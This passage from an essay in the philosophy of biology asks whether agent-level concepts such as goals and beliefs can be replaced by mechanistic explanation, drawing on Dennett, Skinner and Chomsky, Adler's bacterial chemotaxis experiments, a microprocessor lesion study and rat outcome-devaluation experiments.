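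Dennett's view is largely realist. He held that a pattern exists even if nobody notices it, and that creatures with other senses might find patterns we miss. He pointed out that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but not by betting on them. He also denied that his account leaves beliefs without effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the size of the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. He thought anyone who finds such a pattern has found a cause.

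But Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data and that both patterns could be real. One might bet on the next dot using only the black squares and expect to be wrong a third of the time. The other might find some order in the noise and be wrong only 5% of the time, but have to work much harder for each bet. Both would make money. Similarly, two people who know Ella well might interpret her beliefs and desires differently, predict her behaviour equally well over the years, yet disagree about whether she will take her own life. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs, even after one prediction had come true.

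In Dennett's view, the patterns don't depend on us, but which of them we use may depend on how much error we can tolerate and how much calculation we can do. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know what an agent is really trying to do. Dennett called his position "mild realism" and declined to say whether it was a form of realism or of instrumentalism, the view that a theory is only a tool for prediction.

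Real patterns may also be too easy to find. James McAllister criticised the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward for not explaining how to tell which of the many patterns in data are evidence of something in the world. A similar question applies to Dennett's definition, since almost any regularity shortens a description a little. Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a certain pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. The test would count against an interpretation that needs special allowances at every step.

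Dennett conceded to eliminativists that predictions from physics are more reliable than those from the intentional stance whenever the two conflict and someone can do the calculation. He accepted that neuroscience might one day reveal a pattern so much better that people would abandon the concept of belief, as Churchland expects, but he was ready to bet against it. A neuroscientist who explained every exception might end up with a description hardly shorter than the bit map.

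### Mechanisms and their phenomena

A pattern can be real in Dennett's sense whatever produces it. Philosophers known as the "new mechanists" study how scientists discover what produces such patterns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, their questions became a major focus of the philosophy of science around 2000. Carl Craver and others in this group hold that a mechanism is always the mechanism *of* some phenomenon. The heart, for example, pumps blood and makes the sounds that a doctor hears through a stethoscope, but an explanation of the sounds has to mention vibrations that hardly matter to the pumping.

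Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, use the example of scissors to explain Craver's criteria for what belongs to a mechanism. A component must be part of the system, and changing what either one does must change what the other does. The blades meet both conditions. Fingers do not meet the second, because they move the blades but the blades do not normally move them. An explanation of cutting still has to mention the fingers, but as an outside influence.

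Interneuron 9 in Beer's agent passes both tests. When Beer kept it active for longer, the agent missed the circle, and its activity is different when the agent avoids an object. The falling circle fails the second test because nothing the agent does affects how it falls, so it is not a component of the mechanism by Craver's standard. This is compatible with de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's claim that the circle is part of what it is to catch a circle.

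In other cases, the mechanism extends beyond the agent's body. Miłkowski and colleagues cite Edwin Hutchins's study of how an airliner's crew keep track of the speeds they need. Much of the remembering depends on devices in the cockpit and on how the two pilots use them together, so a complete theory of each pilot's memory would not explain how the crew remember the speeds. William Bechtel advises mechanists to look down at the parts, around at how they are organised, and up at the larger setting.

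Defenders of this view concede a good deal to opponents of eliminativism. Researchers have to say what an organism does before they can look for the mechanism, and they have to take its surroundings into account. They can't always identify the phenomenon from the data alone. Miłkowski and colleagues give the example of our capacity to produce an unlimited number of sentences. Nobody has ever observed this, since a person produces only finitely many sentences in a lifetime, but linguists have theoretical reasons for describing the capacity as unlimited.

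Mechanists concede to eliminativists that the parts, their activities, their organisation and their surroundings do all the explaining, and that an agent-level description only identifies what they explain. Mechanists also don't require the description of what is being explained to mention an agent. For example, a researcher may choose to explain the angle of a frog's tongue rather than the frog's hunting.

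"Mechanism" has become a very broad term. The components of Hutchins's cockpit include two pilots who read instruments and talk to each other. An explanation of how the cockpit remembers a speed is mechanistic by the standards of Miłkowski and colleagues, but it assumes that the pilots can read and understand. Anyone who wanted to replace the concept of an agent would still have to explain those abilities without treating the pilots as agents.

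Miłkowski and colleagues also use a case that casts doubt on Dennett's view that we talk about beliefs mainly to predict one another. Someone who believes that it is raining will fetch an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, thinks she knows where the umbrella is, and doesn't mind going to get it. Many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any short stretch of behaviour, and searching through them would take too long in a conversation. Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people are predictable mainly because they imitate, teach and correct one another until they behave alike. On his view, the practice of ascribing beliefs evolved to justify behaviour, especially behaviour that looks odd. In support, Miłkowski and colleagues cite a finding that adults mention reasons more often when they want an action to look good.

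This objection applies to ascribing detailed beliefs and desires, but not to using simpler agent-level concepts. Miłkowski and colleagues interpret Dennett as arguing in his later work that we mostly track how whole organisms relate to what matters to them, without guessing at hidden causes.

### The Kantian view

Desmond and Huneman argue in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* that biologists have no choice about whether to see organisms as agents, whereas mechanists hold that researchers can choose which phenomenon to explain. Desmond and Huneman separate the question of whether agency is part of the world independently of us from the question of whether we could replace explanations that mention it without losing anything. Many behavioural ecologists treat an animal's goals as shorthand for natural selection, so for them agency is replaceable and not a further part of the world. Walsh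 holds that it is real and irreplaceable. Desmond and Huneman think it is irreplaceable but not a further part of the world.

One argument for keeping both kinds of explanation begins with attempts to replace the concept of an agent. Physicists have proposed an upper limit on how fast bacteria can replicate, but they are a long way from explaining behaviour by statistical physics. Natural selection is a more serious candidate. It can explain why bryozoans, tiny animals that live in colonies, grow spines when they detect chemicals from sea slugs. But when an organism responds well to surroundings that none of its ancestors met, selection for the old behaviour does not explain why the new behaviour works. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a mechanism that evolved for one environment also suited a very different one.

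Defenders of selection can answer that flexibility itself evolved, and that the new surroundings resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Desmond and Huneman accept that this reply might succeed. They conclude only that agency *may* be indispensable, because biologists have no settled way to decide when two environments count as the same for selection.

Their stronger argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). The laws of physics hold whether an egg develops into a chicken or into something deformed, so they alone do not explain why we usually get a chicken. Kant compared this to finding a regular hexagon drawn in the sand. The wind and waves could have left any number of shapes, so we assume that someone had a hexagon in mind. We likewise need the idea of the whole organism to understand how its parts fit together. But Kant called this idea "regulative",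 meaning that it guides our investigation and does not describe something we have found.

Desmond and Huneman extend the argument to behaviour. They think any finite reasoner, even one as powerful as the largest supercomputer, would need the concept of agency. Such a reasoner might predict an organism perfectly from its mechanisms and still not understand what the organism was doing. Dennett, by contrast, attributed much of the intentional stance's value to the calculation it saves.

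The argument from hexagons is weak because physical laws sometimes favour a regular shape. Snow crystals are hexagonal, and so are the cells of circulating liquid that can form in a heated pan. Kant also wrote long before Darwin, who showed how parts could come to fit together without anyone having the whole in mind. Kant's examples are mostly about organs and development, and Desmond and Huneman themselves say that functions belong to an organism's traits while agency belongs to the whole organism. Someone could therefore accept that we need the idea of a working eye without accepting that a frog has goals.

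They also dismiss too quickly the possibility that agency is both real and replaceable. They argue that if we can do without a concept, we should remove it from our picture of the world, following Ockham's razor (the principle that we should not assume more things than we need). But light is still real even though physicists reduced it to electromagnetic radiation, and a reductionist would say the same about agency.

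### Four concepts of an agent

Whether we can do without the concept of an agent depends on which concept we mean. Samir Okasha distinguishes four in *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2024):

| Concept | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | The immediate cause of its behaviour is inside it. | A rat that moves its own paw, as opposed to one whose paw an experimenter moves |
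| Intelligent agent | It senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. | A thermostat, or a plant growing towards light |
| Rational agent | Its choices are consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a single goal. | An animal that prefers A to B and B to C, and also prefers A to C |
| Intentional agent | Its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour. | A person who drives to a shop for milk |

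The second concept comes from artificial intelligence and the third from economics. Beer's agent meets the first two requirements but not the fourth, as do bacteria and many cells in our bodies. If "agent" means only something that senses and responds, eliminativists can't reasonably deny that agents exist, but this does little to help their opponents, because thermostats also sense and respond.

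Okasha also finds two reasons why biologists talk about agents. Some want to say what makes organisms special. The second concept comes closest to doing this, but it doesn't capture the independence that distinguishes an organism from its own immune system, which also senses and responds. Others want to understand how behaviour evolved, and find it helpful to treat an organism *as if* it were choosing the best means to an end. A discussion of Okasha's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a cactus, treated as having the goal of surviving and using its spines as a strategy against animals that would eat it. Describing a cactus this way doesn't commit anyone to thinking that it has goals. The two projects need different concepts, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

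### Goals as shorthand

Bourrat and Barron similarly separate whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether explaining it by goals is useful. They identify candidates with a test that moves the thing to another place in its normal environment. A heart fails this test, yet "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all that a student needs. A step-by-step explanation would need a book to cover blood flow through elastic vessels, muscle chemistry and the workings of nerves. Biologists also speak of genes as trying to spread copies of themselves, although a single human gene fails the test too.

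Even when something passes the test, scientists can explain it without mentioning goals, as when they describe how a bacterium switches its genes on and off. Bourrat and Barron accept only goals that physics and chemistry could in principle explain, and they doubt that Walsh showed that any others exist.

An explanation by goals is shorter and takes less computation because it leaves out detail, and Bourrat and Barron warn that it can mislead for the same reason. In the 1960s, V. C. Wynne-Edwards explained some animal behaviour as being for the good of the group. Critics objected that he had ignored what happens to individuals. An animal that holds back for the good of its group may leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't, and the restraint may then disappear. People may also start to take explanations by goals literally, when they were meant as shorthand.

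The danger comes from leaving out exceptions. Dennett's shorter description of his pictures includes every dot that doesn't fit the pattern, so it loses nothing. Biologists who say that workers serve the queen omit the exceptions, and nobody can tell from the statement alone where it will fail. The heart example also exaggerates how much shorter such descriptions are. "For pumping blood" is much shorter than a book on the circulation partly because it answers a different one of Tinbergen's questions.

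Bourrat and Barron deliberately avoid deciding whether anything really has goals. When they test whether something is a candidate for having goals, they consider only survival and reproduction, and set aside whether a cheetah's goal is to catch a gazelle or to have cubs. This makes their advice easy to follow, but it also means the test hardly matters if biologists may use goals in explanations wherever they help. Beer's agent fails the test because it neither maintains itself nor reproduces, yet "it moved left to get under the circle" is still a convenient explanation. The test is more useful as a warning against crediting a part with a goal that belongs to the whole, for example by saying that a heart is trying to stay alive.

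## Can the relevant causes be found without agent-level concepts?

Mechanists such as Craver say that researchers have to know what an organism does before they can look for the mechanism. It doesn't follow that they have to describe it as seeking or avoiding anything. They might be able to find out what it responds to by changing its surroundings one thing at a time and recording its movements. Behaviourist psychologists worked like this for much of the twentieth century. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), B. F. Skinner extended the method from rats and pigeons to people talking.

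### Stimulus control

Skinner's basic apparatus was a box with a bar on one wall. When a rat pressed the bar, a food pellet fell into a tray, and the rat soon pressed more often. If the bar released pellets only while a light flashed, the rat came to press it only then. Skinner said the pellets reinforced the pressing and the light was a stimulus that controlled it.

He defined his terms without referring to goals. The strength of a response was the rate at which the rat kept responding after the pellets stopped. "Drive" was how many hours the rat had gone without food. An experimenter could therefore predict when a rat would press the bar without saying that it was hungry, wanted a pellet or took the light as a sign that one was available.

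This works well inside the box, because the experimenter decides when the light flashes and can check whether the rat's pressing changes. An opponent might object that Skinner used food because he already knew what rats want. Skinner could answer that a reinforcer is anything that makes a response more frequent by following it, and that an experimenter could find reinforcers by trying one thing after another.

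Skinner thought that the same principles would explain speech. He hoped to predict and control what people say from their present surroundings and their history of reinforcement. For example, if someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner thought that very subtle properties of the painting controlled the remark.

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked this idea in his influential *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He pointed out that the same person might instead have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, was hanging too low or was hideous. Skinner would have to say that a different property of the painting controlled each remark. Similarly, if we look at a red chair and say "red", the stimulus is its redness, and if we say "chair", the stimulus is whatever makes it a chair. Chomsky concluded that "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response",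 since any object has as many properties as we have ways of describing it and we can always find a suitable one afterwards.

Chomsky thought Skinner faced a dilemma. If a stimulus is any physical event that an organism *can* react to, then nobody has shown that behaviour follows laws, because people and animals ignore most such events most of the time. If a stimulus is only an event that the organism *does* react to in a lawful way, then behaviour follows laws by definition, and most of what people do no longer counts as behaviour. Skinner officially adopted the narrow definition, but his examples didn't fit it. He described an envoy's report on events abroad as being under "remote stimulus control", although the envoy gives the report after coming home. Chomsky also said he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", though neither the man nor the city had ever stimulated him.

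When someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", and we infer that the painting's Dutchness was the stimulus, we are inferring what the speaker noticed and was thinking about. Chomsky therefore called talk of stimulus control a disguised retreat to mentalistic psychology. If he is right, Skinner used agent-level concepts to pick out the relevant causes and then gave those causes a different name. Skinner also inferred the cause from the outcome, as DiFrisco and Gawne say biologists do when they attribute a goal to a stem cell.

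### What the behaviourists could answer

Skinner never replied to the review. In a passage quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 26* (2023), he admitted that he had probably been shirking a responsibility and said he was glad Kenneth MacCorquodale had answered it. MacCorquodale (1970), in *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, defended the book as a hypothesis that the principles found in the laboratory are enough to explain speech. Nobody had refuted this hypothesis or tested it properly. He also stressed that many variables act on a speaker at once, so our inability to predict a remark from the painting alone doesn't count against Skinner.

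This is a fair reply to the charge that stimulus control is empty in principle. An experimenter can vary the painting, the listener and what someone has just said, and see which remarks become more likely. If we ask visitors which country the painter came from, many more will say "Dutch". But Skinner's book contained no such experiments, so the reply supports a possible research programme but not Skinner's own explanations.

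With animals, experimenters did identify the stimulus independently of the response they wanted to explain. In 1961, the psychologist George Reynolds gave two pigeons food for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, and none for pecking at a white circle on a green one. He then showed them the shapes and colours separately. One pigeon pecked mainly at the triangle and the other mainly at the red. Both had had the same training, so Reynolds could not have known in advance which feature each would respond to, but after testing them he could predict what they would do next. He found the difference between the birds just by counting pecks, although the title of his paper, "Attention in the Pigeon", sounds like an agent-level description.

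The method is much harder to apply to speech. We can get someone to say "Dutch" by asking where the painter was born, by asking which school the painting belongs to, or by handing over a form with a blank for nationality. These prompts have in common the question we are asking, just as a supermarket and a neighbour's house have in common that John thinks he can get milk there. They don't share any sound or shape that would explain the answer. Learning to respond to each prompt separately, as a behaviourist might suggest, wouldn't explain how we answer questions whose wording we have never heard before.

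Chomsky thought that to predict what a complex organism or machine will do, we need to know its internal structure and how it processes information, as well as what is happening around it. His objection counts against looking for the causes of speech only in the speaker's surroundings and past. Someone who wants to explain behaviour by mechanisms can accept this objection and look for causes inside the speaker too.

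### Adler's bacteria

Bacteria are a better test than people, because biologists can change both their surroundings and their genes. Many swimming bacteria gather around certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler asked whether *Escherichia coli* detects the chemical itself or something it gains by consuming the chemical, such as energy. Most biologists then favoured energy, which would mean that a bacterium moves towards glucose because the glucose is benefiting it.

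Adler reported his results in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969). Lecuit reproduces its opening pages in *Cellular Motility*, for a course on how cells move. Adler adapted a method the botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer invented in the 1880s. He filled a very thin glass tube with a solution of the chemical and pushed its open end into a drop of liquid full of bacteria. The chemical leaked out and was more concentrated near the tube. After an hour he took the tube out, washed the outside, and spread the contents on a plate. Each bacterium grew into a visible colony, and he counted the colonies the next day.

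In an hour, about 3,000 bacteria enter a tube by chance, so Adler subtracted this number from the count. For glucose at the best concentration, this left more than 100,000. "Attracted" therefore meant only that more bacteria had entered the tube than would have without the chemical. With very strong solutions the count fell, because so much of the chemical leaked out that the bacteria gathered outside the tube.

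The bacteria gathered around several chemicals they could use, including glucose, galactose, ribose and the amino acids serine and aspartate. They could also live on glycerol, gluconate or pyruvate, but none of these attracted them. The pyruvate result was especially informative because *E. coli* turns serine into pyruvate. If the bacteria moved towards serine because of something they got from consuming it, then pyruvate, which they readily consumed, should have attracted them too. Adler also checked whether these chemicals disrupted chemotaxis. When he mixed them with an attractant, the bacteria still responded to the attractant.

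Other chemicals attracted bacteria that could not use them. One was D-fucose, a sugar that closely resembles galactose but that *E. coli* can hardly break down. Adler also tested two mutant strains that could not consume galactose. One had faults in three genes for enzymes needed to break it down, and the other lacked those genes. Both strains were still strongly attracted to galactose. Their numbers peaked at a slightly lower concentration than those of normal bacteria, perhaps because normal bacteria change the distribution of galactose by eating it as they swim. Adler had purified the galactose to make sure the mutants were not responding to traces of glucose.

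Mutants of the opposite kind could still consume a certain chemical but no longer gathered around it. Adler concluded that consuming a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for being attracted to it, and that the bacteria have receptors that detect the chemicals themselves. Hazelbauer, who joined Adler's laboratory as a student in 1968, describes the response in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2012) as "independent of benefit".

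Adler's group also sorted the receptors by experiment. They put a lot of one chemical throughout the liquid and tested whether the bacteria still gathered around another. Chemicals with similar structures interfered with one another, while unrelated ones generally did not, which suggested that similar chemicals share a receptor.

### How the receptors steer the cell

*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a more or less random new direction. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope. One normal bacterium made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, while a mutant that did not respond to any chemical made only one run in the 7.2 seconds they tracked it.

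Hazelbauer describes how the receptors affect the runs. An enzyme attached to the receptors adds a phosphate group to a protein called CheY. This form of CheY binds to the motors that turn the cell's flagella and makes them rotate clockwise, which causes a tumble. When an attractant binds to a receptor, the enzyme becomes less active, less CheY reaches the motors, and the cell tumbles less often. Slower chemical changes to the receptors then return the enzyme to its earlier activity. Because this takes about four seconds longer than the first response, the enzyme's activity depends on whether the concentration has just gone up or down. A cell that happens to be swimming towards more attractant therefore keeps going for longer.

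Berg and Brown also added serine evenly throughout the liquid. The bacteria tumbled less and made longer runs, although no direction led to more serine. This happened because serine binds to receptors, which suppresses tumbling. The result would be puzzling if we had said that a bacterium makes a long run in order to get more serine.

None of these experiments required anyone to describe a bacterium as wanting or seeking anything. Knowing what bacteria eat probably helped Adler choose chemicals to test, which supports the claim that agent-level concepts are useful for *discovering* mechanisms. But his group could also search without relying on that knowledge. His assistant Marge Dahl spent years testing a huge range of compounds, and the laboratory even tried mescaline and LSD. Hazelbauer recalls that LSD made the bacteria tumble. A broad enough search can turn up causes that have nothing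 to do with what an organism needs.

### When consuming the chemical does matter

Adler's conclusion doesn't hold for all bacteria. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, which responds in almost the opposite way. Chemicals that resemble its nutrients do not attract it if it cannot consume them. If experimenters prevent it from consuming one attractant, it stops responding to that attractant but not to others. The better a chemical supports its growth, the more strongly that chemical tends to attract it.

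The evidence about *E. coli* is also more mixed than it seemed in 1969. Other researchers later found that it does gather around glycerol, at concentrations like those Adler used. It responds to oxygen only if it can use the oxygen, and its responses to proline and succinate also seem to depend on metabolism. These findings suggest that *E. coli* has more than one way of steering. They don't undo the experiments on galactose, since the mutants gathered around a sugar they could not use.

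Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how simple such steering could be, so they simulated a cell with no receptors. Its metabolism combined material and energy from the surroundings to make a substance that the metabolism itself needed. The more of this substance the cell contained, the more likely it was to tumble, so it mostly ran where resources were scarce and mostly tumbled on the spot where they were plentiful. This was enough to make such cells gather where their metabolism went well. The simulation shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that any real bacterium uses it.

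An opponent of eliminativism may prefer these cases, because the cell responds to whether its surroundings are actually good for it. "It moves towards what it can use" is true of *Azospirillum*, and predicts its response to a new nutrient better than a list of the nutrients already tested. But researchers discovered this the same way Adler discovered the opposite about galactose, by interfering with the cell's metabolism and checking whether its movement changed. Experiments can show whether usefulness affects an organism's movement, and the answer varies from one species to another.

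### An example with four substances

Adler's experiments involved two different questions, which are easier to keep apart in an invented example. Suppose that we place a source of some substance near a bacterium and record whether the cell has moved towards it a minute later. With plain water in the source, the chance is 0.5. We then try four substances, and in a separate experiment we test whether each of them helps the bacteria to grow:

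| Invented substance | Chance of moving towards it | Does it aid growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Usable sugar | 0.8 | Yes |
| Unusable analogue of the sugar | 0.8 | No |
| Undetected nutrient | 0.5 | Yes |
| Inert dye | 0.5 | No |

The sugar and the analogue each raise the chance by 0.3, and the nutrient and the dye do not change it. We have therefore found, without using any agent-level concept, which substances affect the cell's movement. We could then look for a receptor that binds the sugar and the analogue but not the other two.

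In this example, whether a substance aids growth does not predict whether the bacteria will move towards it. The average chance that they will is (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 for the two substances that aid growth, and the same for the two that don't. Knowing only that a fifth substance was nutritious would therefore give us no more reason to expect the bacteria to move towards it.

But we also need to look at the growth column before we can say that the cell finds *food* when it reaches the sugar, makes a *mistake* when it swims to the analogue, or misses a *chance* when it ignores the nutrient. The cell moves towards the sugar and the analogue in exactly the same way, so its movements alone don't show that one is a success and the other a mistake.

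A movement's effect on growth isn't enough to make it a mistake either. Half of the cells move towards the dye, which does them no good, but we wouldn't call this a mistake because the dye didn't affect where they went. Even with the analogue, if 80 of 100 nearby cells move towards it, about 50 would have gone that way without it. Assuming that the analogue turns no cell away, it caused only about 30 of the 80 movements, and we can't tell which ones. A movement is a mistake only if the substance affected it and the result was bad by some standard.

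Suppose we delete the genes that the cell needs to digest the sugar. Its chance of moving towards the sugar remains 0.8, but the entry in the growth column changes from "yes" to "no". The same movement, with the same causes, would now be a mistake. Adler's galactose mutants were real bacteria in this position. Failing to benefit from the sugar did not change how they swam during the experiment, although over many generations it could affect which receptors survived.

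### Who decides that growth is the standard?

The growth column may seem to give the eliminativist all she needs. We can measure growth by counting cells, as Adler counted colonies, and counting cells is no more agent-level than recording where they swim. On this view, "The bacterium made a mistake" is just short for "A substance attracted the bacterium but did not help it grow."

Her opponent will ask why we chose growth. We could have added columns for whether each substance is blue, is expensive, or makes the water cloudy, and none of them would have led us to talk about mistakes. We chose growth because we already thought of a bacterium as a living thing that needs to feed itself. If so, we made the agent-level judgement before we measured anything, and only hid it under a neutral column heading.

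The eliminativist can say that the choice of what counts as a mistake reflects what *we* are interested in, as when a gardener calls a plant a weed. A doctor trying to lure bacteria into a trap might count movement towards a sugar analogue they can't use as a success. This makes "mistake" depend on us and not on the bacterium. The view is consistent, but it has the drawback of implying that a bacterium starving beside a source of useless sugar is no more mistaken than a drop of oil that floats to the wrong side of a glass.

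A mechanist has a better answer if she accepts natural selection as a substitute for goals. The receptor exists because cells with it grew more than cells without it, so growth is the relevant standard. A crystal also grows in some solutions and not in others, but selection did not shape it, so a crystal that fails to grow has not missed a chance.

The standard is still harder to choose than the example suggests. *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain* reports that, in a strain of *Pseudomonas syringae* that infects kiwifruit plants, attraction to a group of small acids only partly matches how well the strain can use them as nutrients. It also notes that bacteria move towards some chemicals that they can't consume but that may be signals from a host. Suppose that our unusable analogue leaks from the roots of a plant that is full of nutrients. The analogue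 fails the growth test, yet a cell that follows it may end up better off than one that doesn't. To decide whether the cell made a mistake, we have to look at what usually happens to cells that follow the analogue in their normal habitat.

Selection can also account for this case, because what matters is whether responding to the signal helped the cell's ancestors. The opponent can reply that biologists only looked for such a benefit because they assumed that the behaviour made sense for the cell as a whole. But that assumption only leads them to suspect a benefit. They can test whether there was one by comparing how cells grow with and without the receptor.

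An eliminativist who wants to avoid all standards has to give up "defective" as well as "mistake". Adler isolated mutants that swam normally but did not respond to any attractant, and he described them as *defective* at some point after the receptors. A defect is a failure to do what a part is supposed to do, so it requires a standard, as a mistake does. The eliminativist could redefine "defective" as "different from the normal strain", but then a rare mutant that found food more efficiently would also be defective. Biologists who explain things by mechanisms use such words constantly. Since they apply them to proteins, a standard of success is not enough to show that we need the concept of an agent.

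Error is therefore a serious problem for someone who thinks that recording causes and movements is enough, but a smaller one for someone who adds evolutionary history. The problem gets worse with human speech. A visitor who says "Dutch" in front of a Flemish painting has made a mistake, even if no one's growth or reproduction ever depended on knowing where painters came from. Skinner might have said that it is a mistake because other people would correct her. But if everyone in the museum thought the painting was Dutch, they would all be wrong. Whether the visitor is wrong depends on where the painter came from and what she meant, not on growth or approval. It is difficult to see how to explain what she meant without treating her as someone who makes claims about paintings.

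### Removing the parts of a microprocessor

We can know which parts of a system make a difference and still not understand how it works. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a chip found in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Engineers understand completely how it works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out by moving or combining numbers, and then reads the next one. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal any of these steps.

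Other enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of such a chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. They had also written a simulation detailed enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's "behaviours". Because the simulation was slow, they studied only how each game started up, without anyone playing it.

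Neuroscientists often try to find out what part of a brain does by studying animals in which it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game would still start:

| Effect of removing a transistor | Number of transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
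| Some games start and others don't | 385, by subtraction | 11% |

Some transistors were necessary for just one game. They belong to circuits that do simple things such as adding two numbers, and which games need a given circuit may depend largely on how the programmers happened to write the games. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude from this result alone that one had found the *Donkey Kong* transistors.

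Suppose, for example, that two games run on the same chip, but only the second adds 1 and 1 while starting up. To do this in binary, the chip has to carry a 1, just as we do when we add 5 and 5. If we remove the part that does the carrying, only the second game will fail to start. Any program that adds 1 and 1 would need that part, even though this result might lead us to call it a "second-game circuit".

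We could discover the part's real job by removing it and having the chip add 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1. Only the last sum would come out wrong. Jonas and Kording similarly say that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. But we would think to test these sums only if we already suspected that the chip adds numbers.

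Their other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some nerve cells fire more in response to a certain kind of stimulus, but these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. The average activity of whole regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the chip's operation. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence one another correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method picked out the chip's clock signal but revealed little about what the chip was computing.

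These results don't show that mechanistic explanation fails, since engineers have an excellent mechanistic explanation of this chip, which students learn. Jonas and Kording tested the methods that neuroscientists commonly use to look for such an explanation, using only three games. They also warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains, which evolved, have many kinds of cell and do far more things at once. By removing a transistor, they could learn that a particular game would not start without it, but not what the transistor contributed.

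To understand that, they would have needed concepts such as *adder* and *register*, which describe what a group of transistors does within the chip. These are subagent-level concepts, since an adder doesn't seek or avoid anything, so an eliminativist can use them freely. The need for them therefore doesn't count against eliminativism, though an opponent might think it does because a list of causes wasn't enough without some account of function.

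Jonas and Kording also knew from the beginning what the chip as a whole was doing, since they could see which game it was running, but this didn't help them find the adders. If anything, it suggested the wrong question, because it divided the chip's activity into *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, while the circuits are organized by operations such as adding and storing. The chip did not evolve, so it is not an agent by de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's standard and can't refute what they say about frogs. But a physiologist who knows that a frog hunts flies could make the same mistake if she removed nerve cells one by one and expected to find some used only for hunting.

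## Do agent-level concepts predict anything that mechanisms do not?

A physiologist who knows that a frog hunts flies can predict where its tongue will go, even though that knowledge may lead her to look for the wrong parts inside it. An eliminativist can accept such predictions as a stopgap until someone works out the mechanism. Agent-level concepts would deserve a more permanent place if they predicted behaviour that mechanistic explanations get wrong or leave out. To test whether they do, we need a way to identify an animal's goal other than watching the animal pursue it. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that biologists have one, but psychologists have used one on rats since the early 1980s. They change how much a rat likes its reward, then check whether the rat still works to get it.

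### Spoiling a rat's food

A hungry rat that has earned food pellets by pressing a lever will press it again. Perhaps each pellet strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat would then press much as a leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee, and it need not have learned anything about pellets. Or perhaps the rat has learned that pressing brings pellets, and presses because it wants one.

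In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell these explanations apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Later, without letting the rats press the lever, they gave one group pellets together with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. The other group got the pellets and the injection at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave both groups the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

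The experimenters tested the rats without pellets because a rat that pressed out of habit might otherwise taste a disgusting pellet and learn to stop. Since no pellets came, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought pellets, and that pellets were now unpleasant. As *Investigating habits* explains, a change in the outcome's value should not affect a reflex-like link that does not represent the outcome. The rats had not been pressing when they fell ill, so nothing had weakened the link.

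Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. They also use "goal-directed" more narrowly than biologists who apply the term to bacteria. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) write in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that devaluation should directly affect an action only if the agent knows the action leads to the outcome and can judge the outcome by its own current needs and desires.

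Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats he had rewarded for 100 presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats he had rewarded for 500 kept pressing for pellets they no longer liked. Their pressing had apparently become a habit triggered by the lever and its surroundings.

These experiments answer part of the complaint that nobody can measure a goal. Before devaluation, both groups of rats pressed the lever for food, and an observer could have said that both wanted pellets. The experimenters then changed the value of the pellets and found that only one group was still pressing for them. They measured separately how much the rats ate, so they didn't infer the goal from the pressing they wanted to explain. But the test doesn't extend easily to ferns or yeast, and DiFrisco and Gawne already accept that some animals with complex nervous systems may have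 goals in the cognitive sense.

A mechanist can also claim the result as support. Adams and Dickinson found evidence against one proposed mechanism, a direct link from stimulus to movement, and for another, in which the rat's brain connects pressing with pellets and tracks their value. If "the rat wants a pellet" refers to the second mechanism, the experiment supports reducing the concept of wanting to that mechanism. But it counts against eliminating the concept, because the explanation without wanting made the wrong prediction for moderately trained rats.

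### What brain lesions add

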